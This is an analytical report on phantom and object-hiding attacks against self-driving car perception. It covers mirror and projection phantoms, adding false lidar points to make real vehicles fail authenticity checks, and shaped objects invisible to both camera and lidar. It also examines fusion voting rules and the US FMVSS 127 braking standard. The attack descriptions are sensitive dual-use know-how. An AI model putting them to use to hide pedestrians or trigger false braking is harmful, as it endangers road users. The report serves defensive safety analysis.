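In the recordings with the largest mirrors, a phantom lay close enough to the car's path to risk a stop in 41 of 85 scans. With the MirrorGuard filter on, that happened in one scan. In 20 simulated drives past a mirror with the filter on, Autoware never stopped for the phantom. Across all nine recordings, the filter removed 483 of the 22.9 million points that did not belong to a phantom. Autoware's detector found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it found without the filter, a loss of about 0.6%.

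The same evaluation shows that learned checks can transfer badly to new conditions. Bouferroum and colleagues trained five neural networks and other learned models on the recordings. The model that caught the most phantom points caught 98% of them, but only 50% when the mirror stood at an angle outside its training range. When trained only on simulated data, all five removed far more real points than phantom points from the real recordings. MirrorGuard, which uses fixed physical rules, kept its accuracy. GhostBusters is also a learned check, so its results on nine surfaces may not hold on others.

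The evidence for MirrorGuard is also limited. The recordings come from one closed site, where the car moved at about 8 km/h. Three of the filter's five designers had worked on the original attack. The designers have not yet tested the filter specifically on glass façades and wet roads, which produce reflections without any attacker, or in a real car that brakes based on the filtered data.

### Making a real person look fake

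If a car ignores every object that fails an authenticity check, an attacker can hide a real object, such as a person, by making it fail the check. This can happen even if the detector works perfectly and the person is in full view of every sensor.

Hallyburton and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in CARLO, a defence against phantom attacks. They added false points behind real vehicles in recorded data, so that the laser beams seemed to pass through the vehicles. The points did not need a careful pattern, and they made CARLO reject more than 40% of vehicles 50 metres away. An attacker could therefore use the defence to hide real vehicles.

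Shadow-Catcher's designers anticipated such an attack. When a shadow contains unexpected points, their second classifier tries to distinguish a phantom from a real object whose shadow someone has disturbed. In their analysis, an attacker needed at least 200 false points to make a real object pass for a phantom. That was also the most that researchers had managed to inject at the time, and the team expected attackers to improve. The GhostBusters attack tests covered phantoms disguised as real signs, but not real signs altered to look projected.

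MirrorGuard deletes individual points instead of whole objects, which limits the damage when it mistakes part of a real object for a phantom. In simulations with a pedestrian next to a mirror phantom, it removed at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's points. The remaining points would usually be enough for a detector to find the pedestrian, though perhaps not a distant one who returns only a few points.

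The number of wrongly rejected objects understates the danger. In the earlier game between designer and attacker, a cautious braking threshold worked because hiding a pedestrian took a lot of effort and rarely succeeded. A veto that a few false points can trigger makes hiding a pedestrian easier, so an attacker who would otherwise only have stopped the car can cause a collision.

An authenticity check also examines only objects that the detector has reported. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a laser attack that erased a walking pedestrian from a stationary car's lidar data, leaving nothing to check. The same physical evidence can sometimes reveal missed objects. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes a way to locate them from unexplained shadows. Used this way, shadows can only add objects to the detector's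 list.

### A thousand people for each phantom

Even if no one attacks the check, a veto is hard to justify when phantoms are rare. If a car meets one phantom for every million real pedestrians, and its check wrongly rejects one real pedestrian in a thousand, then it wrongly rejects 1,000 pedestrians for each phantom it could catch.

| Real people wrongly rejected | People discarded per phantom, if there is one phantom per million people | People discarded per phantom, if there is one per hundred |
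|---|---|---|
| 6.9% (Shadow-Catcher's first stage, all objects) | 69,000 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.0001 |

The last column could apply to a car that often mistakes posters and reflections for people. A check with an error rate of 0.1% would then remove ten phantoms for each person it discards. If a missed person counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless stop as 10, the check would still prevent only 100 units of harm for every 1,000 it causes.

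Let $\pi$ be the number of phantoms per real pedestrian, $s$ the share of phantoms that the check catches, and $r$ the share of real people it rejects. If the car hits everyone it wrongly ignores, a veto pays only when

$$r < s\,\pi\,\frac{C_{\text{brake}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

With one phantom per million people and the usual penalties, $r$ must be below about one in 100 million. To show that a check is this reliable, its designers would need to test it on roughly 300 million independent encounters with real pedestrians without an error, whereas GhostBusters was tested on 5,108 images.

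Repeating the check on several frames helps less than it seems to, because the same cause can produce an error each time. A person standing in front of a bus, for example, has a confusing lidar shadow in every frame. Two wrong rejections in a row would happen once in a million encounters only if errors were independent. A narrower check is more promising. MirrorGuard acts only where it finds something like a mirror, so most pedestrians would never be at risk from its errors. On two ordinary city drives, it removed nothing above road level from the car's path.

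### Evidence instead of a veto

A planner can treat a failed check as one more piece of evidence about whether an object exists. In terms of odds, the calculation is

$$\text{odds after failing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{s}$$

Suppose a check has an $r$ of 0.1% and an $s$ of 99.4%. If the odds that a clearly visible pedestrian is real are a million to one in favor, a failed check lowers them to about 1,000 to one, so the car should still brake. If a faint detection has a 2% chance of being real, a failed check lowers that chance to 0.002%, and the car can drive on.

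Passing the check raises the odds that a detection is real by a factor of $(1-r)/(1-s)$, about 167. A car with a 1% threshold would ignore a detection with only a 0.5% chance of being real. If that detection passes the check, the chance rises to 46% and the car brakes. The same check can therefore prevent both needless stops and missed detections.

This result holds only if the check works equally well on bushes, reflections and projections, and if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. Neither is certain, and a person in a dark coat, for example, may be hard for both the check and the detector. An attacker can also design a phantom that passes the check, which then makes the car more confident that the phantom is real. Treating the check's output as evidence limits the harm from ordinary errors, but not from an attacker who has studied the check.

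A planner could also respond to a failed check by braking more gently. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² instead of 8 needs about 28 metres to stop instead of 16, so gentler braking is safe only for objects more than about 28 metres away. The car would hit a real person 16 metres away at about 35 km/h. The check should therefore affect the braking force only while the car can still stop in time.

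Once the car has stopped or slowed to walking pace, a planner can give the check more weight, because the sensors have had time to record the object from several positions and a mistake at that speed would do less harm. This could shorten a false stop, though it would not prevent one.

Other uses of a phantom detector don't change the braking decision. The patent application *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023) describes a system that issues a "phantom projection indicator" when it detects an attack. A car with driver assistance could use this signal to warn the driver that the obstacle may be false. The warning would help with a projection that stays on the road, but a sign that appears for half a second would be gone before the driver looked. In a driverless car, the warning would have to go to a passenger or a remote operator.

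Hau and colleagues also suggest using their check for forensic analysis after an event. A car could save the sensor data whenever an object fails the check, giving investigators the data they need to distinguish an attack from ordinary phantom braking. Most of the saved events would involve real objects, but a person or slower software could sort them later without putting anyone at risk. The records would also provide an estimate of how many phantoms cars encounter per real pedestrian, and the case for a veto depends on that ratio.

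## Should one sensor be enough to trigger braking?

An authenticity check looks for more evidence in one sensor's data. A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings. If the camera detects a pedestrian where the lidar measures empty road, the software needs a rule for combining the two readings. That rule largely determines whether a phantom attack or a hiding attack is easier.

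The simplest rules are to brake when any sensor reports an object, only when all of them do, or when two out of three do. Autoware's tracker follows the "any" rule for detection streams that are allowed to start a track by themselves.

### Errors that happen by chance

Suppose a car has two sensors. Each misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. Under the "any" rule, the car misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. It avoids a false alarm only if both sensors do, so its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Under the "all" rule, the car misses a pedestrian if either sensor does, so its miss rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, while its false alarm rate falls to 0.01² = 0.01%.

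A third sensor of the same quality makes a majority vote possible. If each sensor errs with probability $p$, at least two of the three err with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Any of two | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.03% |
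| All three | 14.3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is the only rule here that reduces both misses and needless stops compared with a single sensor. With the usual penalties of 1,000 for a miss and 10 for a needless stop, it also has the lowest total penalty of the three-sensor rules when the car meets between about 24 and 46,000 empty scenes for every pedestrian in its path. The "any" rule has a lower penalty below that range, and the "all" rule has a lower penalty above it. City driving probably falls within the range, but motorway driving might not, because pedestrians are very rare there.

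### What each rule costs an attacker

If a car brakes when at least $k$ of its $n$ sensors report an object, an attacker has to deceive $k$ sensors to create a phantom and $n-k+1$ to hide a real object. These two numbers add up to $n+1$. Changing $k$ therefore makes one attack harder and the other easier, and the total rises only if the car gets another sensor.

An attacker can also deceive one sensor and hope that another errs by chance. The last two columns show how often this works with the three example sensors.

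| Rule | Sensors needed for a phantom | Sensors needed to hide an object | Phantom succeeds with one | Hiding succeeds with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 1 | 3 | 100% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 1.99% | 9.75% |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |

When an attacker hides a pedestrian from one of three sensors, a car using the majority rule brakes only if both remaining sensors detect the pedestrian. This is the same as the "all" rule for two sensors, and it raises the miss rate from 0.725% to 9.75%.

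The worst expected loss from a one-sensor attack is 10 under "any", 97.5 under "two of three" and 1,000 under "all". "Two of three" does best against chance errors in most traffic, but "any" does better against this attacker if a false stop causes less than about 97.5 units of harm. A false stop just in front of a lorry could cause more harm than that, in which case "two of three" is better.

### Mobileye's definitions of a miss and a ghost

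A well-known argument for majority voting comes from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define sensing errors by their effect on driving. Their planner gives each action $a$ in a scene $s$ a value $Q(s,a)$, which is minus infinity if the action is unsafe. The planner doesn't know the real scene $s$, only the sensed scene $\hat{s}$, and chooses the action $\pi(\hat{s})$ that looks best there. A safety-critical miss occurs when that action is unsafe in reality:

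$$Q(s,\pi(\hat{s})) = -\infty$$

A safety-critical ghost occurs when every action looks unsafe, so the car brakes hard, although a safe action exists:

$$\max_a Q(\hat{s},a) = -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \max_a Q(s,a) > -\infty$$

By this definition, a false pedestrian on the far pavement is not a ghost, because the car can safely drive on. A real car that the software places in the wrong lane may well be one. A later version of the paper defines a ghost more simply as treating a harmless situation as dangerous, and a miss as the reverse.

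The paper's target is no more than one accident caused by such errors in a billion hours. Testing a complete system to that standard would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead propose three subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority. Suppose each makes a given error with probability at most $p$, and any two make it together at most $c$ times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Then

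$$P(\text{miss}) \le 3cp^2 \qquad P(\text{miss or ghost}) \le 6cp^2$$

If $c$ is 1, each subsystem can err about once in 77,000 hours and the whole system still meets the target. Developers could then test each subsystem separately on about 100,000 hours of data.

The saving depends on $c$. If two subsystems always fail together, $c$ equals $1/p$ and the first bound becomes $3p$, which guarantees no improvement from voting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect $c$ to be small because sensors fail for different reasons. Irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but usually not cameras, and bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar may report ghosts from particles in the air. Because these errors are opposite, they do not form a majority for the same mistake.

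### Why sensors fail together

Even a small shared cause of misses can undo much of the benefit. Suppose each example sensor still misses 5% of pedestrians, but dense fog blinds both in 2% of cases. Under the "any" rule, the car misses about 2.1% of pedestrians instead of 0.25%. Testing each sensor alone would not reveal the difference.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW dealt with shared causes in a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In a simplified version of the design, radar, camera and lidar each have their own tracking software, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of the three request one.

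In a worked example in the paper, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. With an allowance for the small sample, their estimated failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Showing this by testing only the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops.

Shared training data can also cause simultaneous failures, because networks that learned from the same drives are likely to be unfamiliar with the same unusual objects. Werling and colleagues' design uses a separate training dataset for each channel to make such failures less likely. Rain also links two problems, because it shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. An estimate that treats linked problems as unrelated will put the risk too low.

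An attacker can cause a shared failure without any bad weather or gap in the data. If someone hid the pedestrian from the best sensor in BMW's example, a miss by either of the other two would be enough for the system to fail. The failure rate would rise to about 0.5%, about 450 times the original estimate, even though the other two sensors worked as well as before.

### One object that deceives several sensors

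A single object can deceive two sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined the common belief that fusion protects a car because an attacker cannot deceive every sensor at once. They used a computer to change the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until neither camera nor lidar software detected it. Unlike a sticker, which affects only the camera's picture, a change of shape also affects the lidar's laser points. The attacker had full knowledge of the fusion software.

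The team tested three types of object in 100 recorded road scenes each, using the fusion software from Apollo and Autoware.AI. The software failed to detect the objects in more than 90% of cases. An object designed for one fusion algorithm also went undetected by another about 75% of the time. A real car's lidar missed a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed it at 85 to 90% of the positions tested. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

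These were hiding attacks, so even the "any" rule would have failed if the car had only a camera and a lidar. A working radar could still have detected the object. But a third sensor adds little against an object that combines smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch to mislead the camera and reflective surfaces to disturb lidar, such as the one described in the survey *Navigating Threats*.

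Even when fusion software looks for agreement between two sensors, an attacker can create a phantom object by deceiving only one. The software often accepts a lidar object if its outline overlaps a camera detection in the image. Hallyburton and colleagues placed a few dozen false lidar points in line with a real vehicle. The camera correctly detected a vehicle in that direction, which made the false object more credible. The attack worked on all five camera–lidar fusion models tested and required no knowledge of how any of them worked.

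One sensor can also be enough when a neural network does the fusion, because the network has no explicit voting rule. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports that a printed patch on a vehicle, designed to fool only the camera, could make camera–lidar networks miss the vehicle, even though these networks get most of their distance information from the lidar.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on either sensor in five camera–radar networks. Blurring or distorting the camera picture made detection much worse. Adding 50% more radar points, all false, lowered the standard detection score of one network from 0.575 to 0.537 and of another from 0.380 to 0.372. The detectors typically pick out possible objects in the picture first and keep only the radar points that match them. False radar points alone are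 therefore unlikely to create a phantom object, but the camera becomes a single point of attack. Because the camera attacks were all blurs and distortions, the results are only weak evidence about projected images of pedestrians.

Few studies have tested fusion this way. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only seven that attacked fusion, three through one sensor and four through several. Researchers who had defeated a single sensor often recommended fusion without testing it. Khan and colleagues then simulated a coordinated attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals, and the fusion software accepted the resulting phantom with high confidence.

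### Decisions that are not yes or no

A majority vote can decide whether to brake, but not every driving decision. Mobileye gives the example of three systems, where one suggests turning left, another turning right and the third going straight, so no option has two votes.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose an arrangement of three systems called Primary–Guardian–Fallback. The Primary proposes an output, such as where the lane runs, and the Guardian only checks whether that output is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the Fallback's output.

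A failure of any one system does no harm. If the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback takes over. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good proposal, the Fallback supplies another. The result is wrong only when at least two of the three fail, so if each fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the combined rate is again

$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

which is 0.725% for systems that each fail 5% of the time. BMW's actual design is similar. Its main channel combines all sensors and drives the car, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two single-sensor checks find a problem.

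The equation counts every failure as equally bad, whether the system misses a real object or detects a phantom one. That matters if the Fallback is more cautious than the Primary. If the Fallback always proposes to stop, an attacker can stop the car every time just by making the Guardian reject good proposals, even though only one system has made a mistake. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares such architectures, rates designs with one safety channel as sensitive to false positives in that channel, and designs that combine several channels as less sensitive. BMW's requirement of two failed checks protects against this weakness.

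### The case for cameras alone

Tesla switched its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the data on phantom braking fit the timing of that change.

Cost is one reason to rely on cameras. Even Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who also want radar and lidar, list the camera's advantages as low price, high resolution and the ability to read signs and lane markings. But cameras measure distance poorly and depend on the light. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who are competitors of Tesla, describe its approach as a bet that one network trained on enough driving data will become reliable enough without separate subsystems. They dispute this, using a simplified mathematical model to show that a network trained on all sensors at once learns the easiest sensor first and takes very long to benefit from the others. Separately trained systems that decide by majority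 vote avoid this problem.

A camera-only car also never has to reconcile conflicting readings from different kinds of sensor. Under the "any" rule, removing the second sensor would cut false alarms from 1.99% to 1%, but misses would rise from 0.25% to 5% unless the camera software improved enough to compensate.

An attacker has to deceive only one kind of sensor in a camera-only car, whether to create a phantom or to hide a real pedestrian. Several cameras facing the same way add little protection, because they all record the same projected picture. However, the car has no radar or lidar, so it isn't affected by false radar echoes, lasers that spoof lidar, or the mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used against lidar. Removing the radar may not have made projected pedestrians more effective, since the Tesla that slowed down for one in the Ben-Gurion test still had its radar.

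### Random failure or an attacker?

Most published safety arguments for these designs deal with random failure. The 2017 Mobileye paper attributes the remaining risk to hardware failures, software failures and sensing mistakes. BMW's framework addresses faults, performance limits and incomplete specifications. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a self-driving car to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to avoid unreasonable risks. A known and cheap attack could count as an unreasonable risk, but the announcement does not mention attackers.

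The evidence about attacks comes mainly from outside researchers, who have tested open-source fusion software and research networks. Their results do not apply directly to the private software of Mobileye, BMW or Waymo, and the companies' failure rates do not apply to attacks. In the Mobileye bound, an object that deceives two subsystems whenever it deceives one raises $c$ from about 1 to $1/p$, which is 77,000 if each subsystem errs once in 77,000 hours.

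Redundancy designed for random failure also gives some protection against attackers, because it rules out the simplest single-sensor phantoms. For example, BMW's two-of-three vote should prevent an emergency stop for a picture that only the camera detects as a person.

### Rules that change when the car suspects an attack

Cao and colleagues observe that as long as one sensor is unaffected, some fusion rule would give the right answer. It is hard to know which sensor is unaffected. Several recent designs try to identify that sensor while the car is driving, and then change the rule.

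In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor looks for inconsistencies between perception models and removes suspect models from the vote. The fallback is a separate path that uses no machine learning and instead fits simple shapes, such as rectangles and cylinders, to the sensor data. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a design intended for attacks as well as faults. It passes control immediately to a trusted backup when a detector signals that the main module has failed or been compromised.

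With the example sensors, a majority vote misses 9.75% of pedestrians when an attacker hides them from one of the three sensors. If the monitor correctly removes that sensor and the car brakes when either of the others reports an object, misses fall to 0.25%, while false alarms rise to 1.99%.

A wrong switch helps the attacker. If the monitor removes a healthy sensor, the car is left with one deceived sensor and one healthy one. The deceived sensor can then create a phantom alone under "any" or hide an object alone under "all". Before the switch, either attack would have required two sensors. An attacker could provoke this mistake by disturbing a healthy sensor just enough to make it look faulty, or by deceiving two sensors in the same way so that the third appears to be wrong.

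Zhou and colleagues propose a more gradual method that changes how much weight each sensor gets. One of its inputs is the disagreement about an object's distance:

$$e = \frac{|d_{\text{camera}} - d_{\text{radar}}|}{\sigma_{\text{camera}} + \sigma_{\text{radar}}}$$

where $d$ is the measured distance and $\sigma$ its uncertainty. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the camera places an object at 20 metres, give or take 2, and the radar measures 50 metres, give or take 1, $e$ is 10, which is a serious conflict. But the number does not show which sensor is wrong, and an attacked sensor may still report a small uncertainty.

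When sensors disagree, Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and trusting the sensor that fits the prediction better. This would work against a phantom that appears suddenly, but it would also make the first sensor to detect a child running out from behind a van look faulty. The paper also suggests weighting the sensors separately for each part of the scene, which would limit how far the error spreads but not prevent it where the child is. Zhou and colleagues offer these ideas as guidance for future designs and have not tested them. They recommend that tests include attacks the system was not trained on and check whether it shifts weight away from the correct sensor.

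A car can also slow down when its sensors disagree, without determining which one is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly expect that in heavy fog, the affected sensors would already make the car drive defensively, so a false emergency stop would do less harm. An attacker could exploit this response to slow traffic, but not to make the car ignore a person.

### Different rules for gentle and hard braking

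The number of sensors needed can depend on how hard the car will brake. In BMW's simplified design, the vote controls only emergency stops, and a separate channel handles ordinary driving. A planner could similarly start to slow down when one sensor detects an object, and wait for a second sensor to detect it before braking hard.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 2 m/s² for an object 40 metres away that only the camera reports. If no second sensor confirms the object, the car will reach it at about 21 km/h. A projected pedestrian would therefore slow the car but not stop it. If the pedestrian is real and an attacker has hidden them from the other two sensors, the car hits them at 21 km/h instead of 50. If an object first appears within about 16 metres, the car has no time to wait for a second sensor, so the designer has to choose between the "any" rule, which lets one spoofed sensor cause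 an emergency stop, and the majority rule, which in the example misses 58 times as many pedestrians.

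## What do safety rules demand about false braking and missed detections?

In the United States, carmakers must certify that every new car meets the federal safety standards, which limits their choice of sensor rules and braking thresholds. One of these standards, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), includes tests for both missed detections and false braking. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg, and expects it to save at least 362 lives a year.

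### What a car must and must not brake for

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the text. In each test for missed detections, the car must not touch a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin.

| Obstacle | Test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
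| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle 12–40 m ahead that starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Day, and darkness in one version |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and darkness |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Day and darkness |

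AEB must also work at speeds above those tested, up to 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians. At those speeds the standard requires the car to brake for an imminent collision, but not necessarily to avoid it.

The standard has two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car approaches a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks. The plate lies flat on the road and is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both, AEB must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

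There are 20 kinds of test for missed detections and four for false braking, counting changes in lighting, direction and driver braking separately. A manufacturer could lower the braking threshold to pass the missed-detection tests and still pass the false-braking tests, as long as the car didn't brake for steel plates or parked vehicles.

The gap between the parked vehicles is also wide. Even a car using the Autoware planner that Wan and colleagues stopped with cardboard boxes would just fit, since that planner needed a gap of 4.4 metres.

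The limit restricts how hard the car brakes but not how much speed it loses. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows the car by about 2.5 m/s, and if the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds late, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres. If the braking lasts five seconds, the car loses 12 m/s and the same delay shrinks the gap by 18 metres, which is most of a one-second gap at 80 km/h. The gentlest slowdowns in the Tesla complaints, 10 mph over three seconds, were about 0.15 g and would have been within the limit.

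None of the tests involves an attacker. Attacks with projected images work best in the dark, but the standard's tests in darkness check only for missed detections. All tests take place in dry weather, with no stationary objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path except the test objects.

Two other provisions affect possible defences against phantoms. Manufacturers may not give ordinary drivers a switch that turns AEB off, so a driver tired of phantom braking cannot simply disable it, although the system may switch off in certain situations, such as towing. The car must also show a warning light if the system adjusts itself so that it would no longer pass the tests. A car that detected a possible attack and moved to a much stricter braking threshold would probably have to show this warning.

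### Does avoiding every collision require more false braking?

Manufacturers argued that it does. Several told NHTSA that to avoid all contact at the proposed speeds, cars would have to brake earlier, before the software could be sure that an obstacle was real or the driver had a chance to steer around it. Honda warned that current systems would have to brake with "significantly reduced recognition reliability". The supplier Bosch reported that in its tests, from about 75 km/h, the system had trouble reliably combining sensor data in time to avoid the obstacle.

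The manufacturers' main proposal was to allow some contact at low speed. How much time this would give the software follows from the earlier formula for the cost of waiting. If a car travelling at speed $v$ can brake at $a$, and the rules let it hit the obstacle at $v_{\text{impact}}$, it can start to brake later by

$$t = \frac{v_{\text{impact}}^2}{2\,a\,v}$$

In petitions against the final rule, manufacturers asked that cars be allowed to hit the dummy at up to 10 km/h. A car travelling at 80 km/h and decelerating at 8 m/s² could then start braking only 0.02 seconds later, which is less than the time between two lidar sweeps. The manufacturers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had earlier suggested allowing cars travelling faster than 30 km/h to hit pedestrians at up to 25 km/h. With the same deceleration, a car travelling at 60 km/h could then start braking 0.18 seconds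 later, enough time for one or two more sweeps, but it would hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h.

The test speed matters much more. The earlier voluntary agreement between carmakers and regulators set AEB tests at no more than 40 km/h. With a braking delay of 0.3 seconds, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from that speed and 38 metres from 80 km/h. At 80 km/h the software therefore has to recognise the obstacle about 27 metres farther away, where a pedestrian or vehicle looks smaller and returns fewer laser points. This makes the manufacturers' concern about false braking a more convincing argument against high test speeds than for allowing light contact.

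NHTSA replied that it did not expect false braking in "well-designed systems". Honda had given the example of a road that curves to the left with a car parked on the right, directly ahead of the approaching car but not in its path. The agency answered that software can work out the shape of the road and collects more data as the car gets closer. It also suggested redundant systems. It refused to lower the requirement to suit the weakest products and said that hitting a pedestrian is not acceptable at any speed.

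NHTSA cited its tests of six models from 2023 as evidence that cars could meet the standard. One model avoided contact at least once in every vehicle test, but in only two of five runs of the hardest one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reported that 33 of 194 systems avoided the pedestrian dummy in all its daytime tests, and 12 of 114 did so in all its night tests.

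In its November 2024 reply to the petitions, NHTSA (2024) cites IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided hitting it in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. These results support the agency's view that the technology can avoid more collisions, but they do not resolve the objection about false braking, because a car that brakes too readily would also do well in the tests.

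### One failure is enough

Manufacturers also asked NHTSA to pass cars that avoid the obstacle in five of seven runs, as its consumer ratings do. The agency refused. It considers AEB mature enough to work every time under nearly ideal conditions, and expects a car to pass every run if NHTSA repeats a test.

A car that avoids the dummy in 80% of runs has an 85% chance of avoiding it in at least five of seven runs, but only a 21% chance of avoiding it in all seven. To have a 95% chance of avoiding it in all seven, the car must avoid the dummy in about 99.3% of runs.

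A manufacturer can reach that reliability with a better detector or by lowering the braking threshold. Lowering the threshold is likely to be cheaper but, unlike improving the detector, it necessarily adds false alarms. The steel plate and the parked vehicles would reveal the lower threshold only if the car reacted to those objects.

### Why only two false-braking tests?

Some suppliers and manufacturers opposed the false-braking tests altogether. ASC, a suppliers' group, argued that engineers could program a car to pass any specific test, and that modern sensors were no longer prone to the errors the tests check for. Others pointed out that two scenes cannot represent everything a car meets on the road. NHTSA agreed that the tests were "by no means comprehensive" but kept them as a minimum. Steel plates are a known problem for some sensors, and the agency wanted to make sure new technology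 did not bring old errors back.

Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted the limit to be zero, because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g, which could also distract the driver. NHTSA answered that very light automatic braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. That argument is reasonable for a brief touch of the brakes, but less reasonable for several seconds of braking just below the limit.

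One alternative NHTSA considered was for manufacturers to keep documents showing that they had followed recognised engineering processes to prevent false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this, while Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict every false alarm. NHTSA decided that testing the finished car was a better check, though it can still request such documents in an investigation.

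The other alternative was to require cars to record significant AEB events, such as those that reduced speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen replied that investigators would usually need camera images to tell whether the braking was justified, and that most current cars could not store them. NHTSA left this requirement out too, but may consider it when it next revises its rules on vehicle data recorders.

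That decision matters more for attacks than for ordinary errors. If a car brakes wrongly at every steel plate, an engineer can reproduce the error by driving over one, but an investigator cannot reproduce a brief phantom without a recording. A threshold of 20 km/h would also have missed the Ben-Gurion test, in which a projected pedestrian slowed the Tesla by only about 6 km/h.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

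Manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the change is only a proposal. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

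NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said one reason was that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add procedures for checking whether AEB detects its own malfunctions.

The agency is asking for data on false-positive braking, the dangers of unexpected braking, and whether the standard is practicable. This reopens the question that manufacturers raised before the 2024 rule. The most useful data would show how often the same cars, running the same software, avoid obstacles and how often they brake unnecessarily, because figures for only one of the errors could support either side.

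Safety groups oppose the delay. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary and warns against weakening the standard itself. She points out that manufacturers already had more than five years and that about 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds it confusing that the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking, while delaying this rule. The National Consumers League (2026) criticised the proposal on the same day.

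Chase's 90% figure shows that AEB is common, but not that it meets the new standard. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) reports that all 20 manufacturers in the voluntary agreement have now fitted AEB to nearly all the vehicles the agreement covers, but the agreement required much less of the systems than the new standard does. A delay would postpone the requirement to avoid collisions at higher speeds and with pedestrians at night, though new cars would still have AEB.

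The courts could also still change the standard. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

### How UN Regulation 152 differs

Many countries, including EU members, base their AEB requirements on UN Regulation 152. It is more lenient than FMVSS 127 about missed detections because it allows low-speed contact in some tests and has a procedure for repeating a failed run. Several manufacturers asked NHTSA to adopt the same approach. The agency refused because it thought this would reduce safety, and noted that the United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation.

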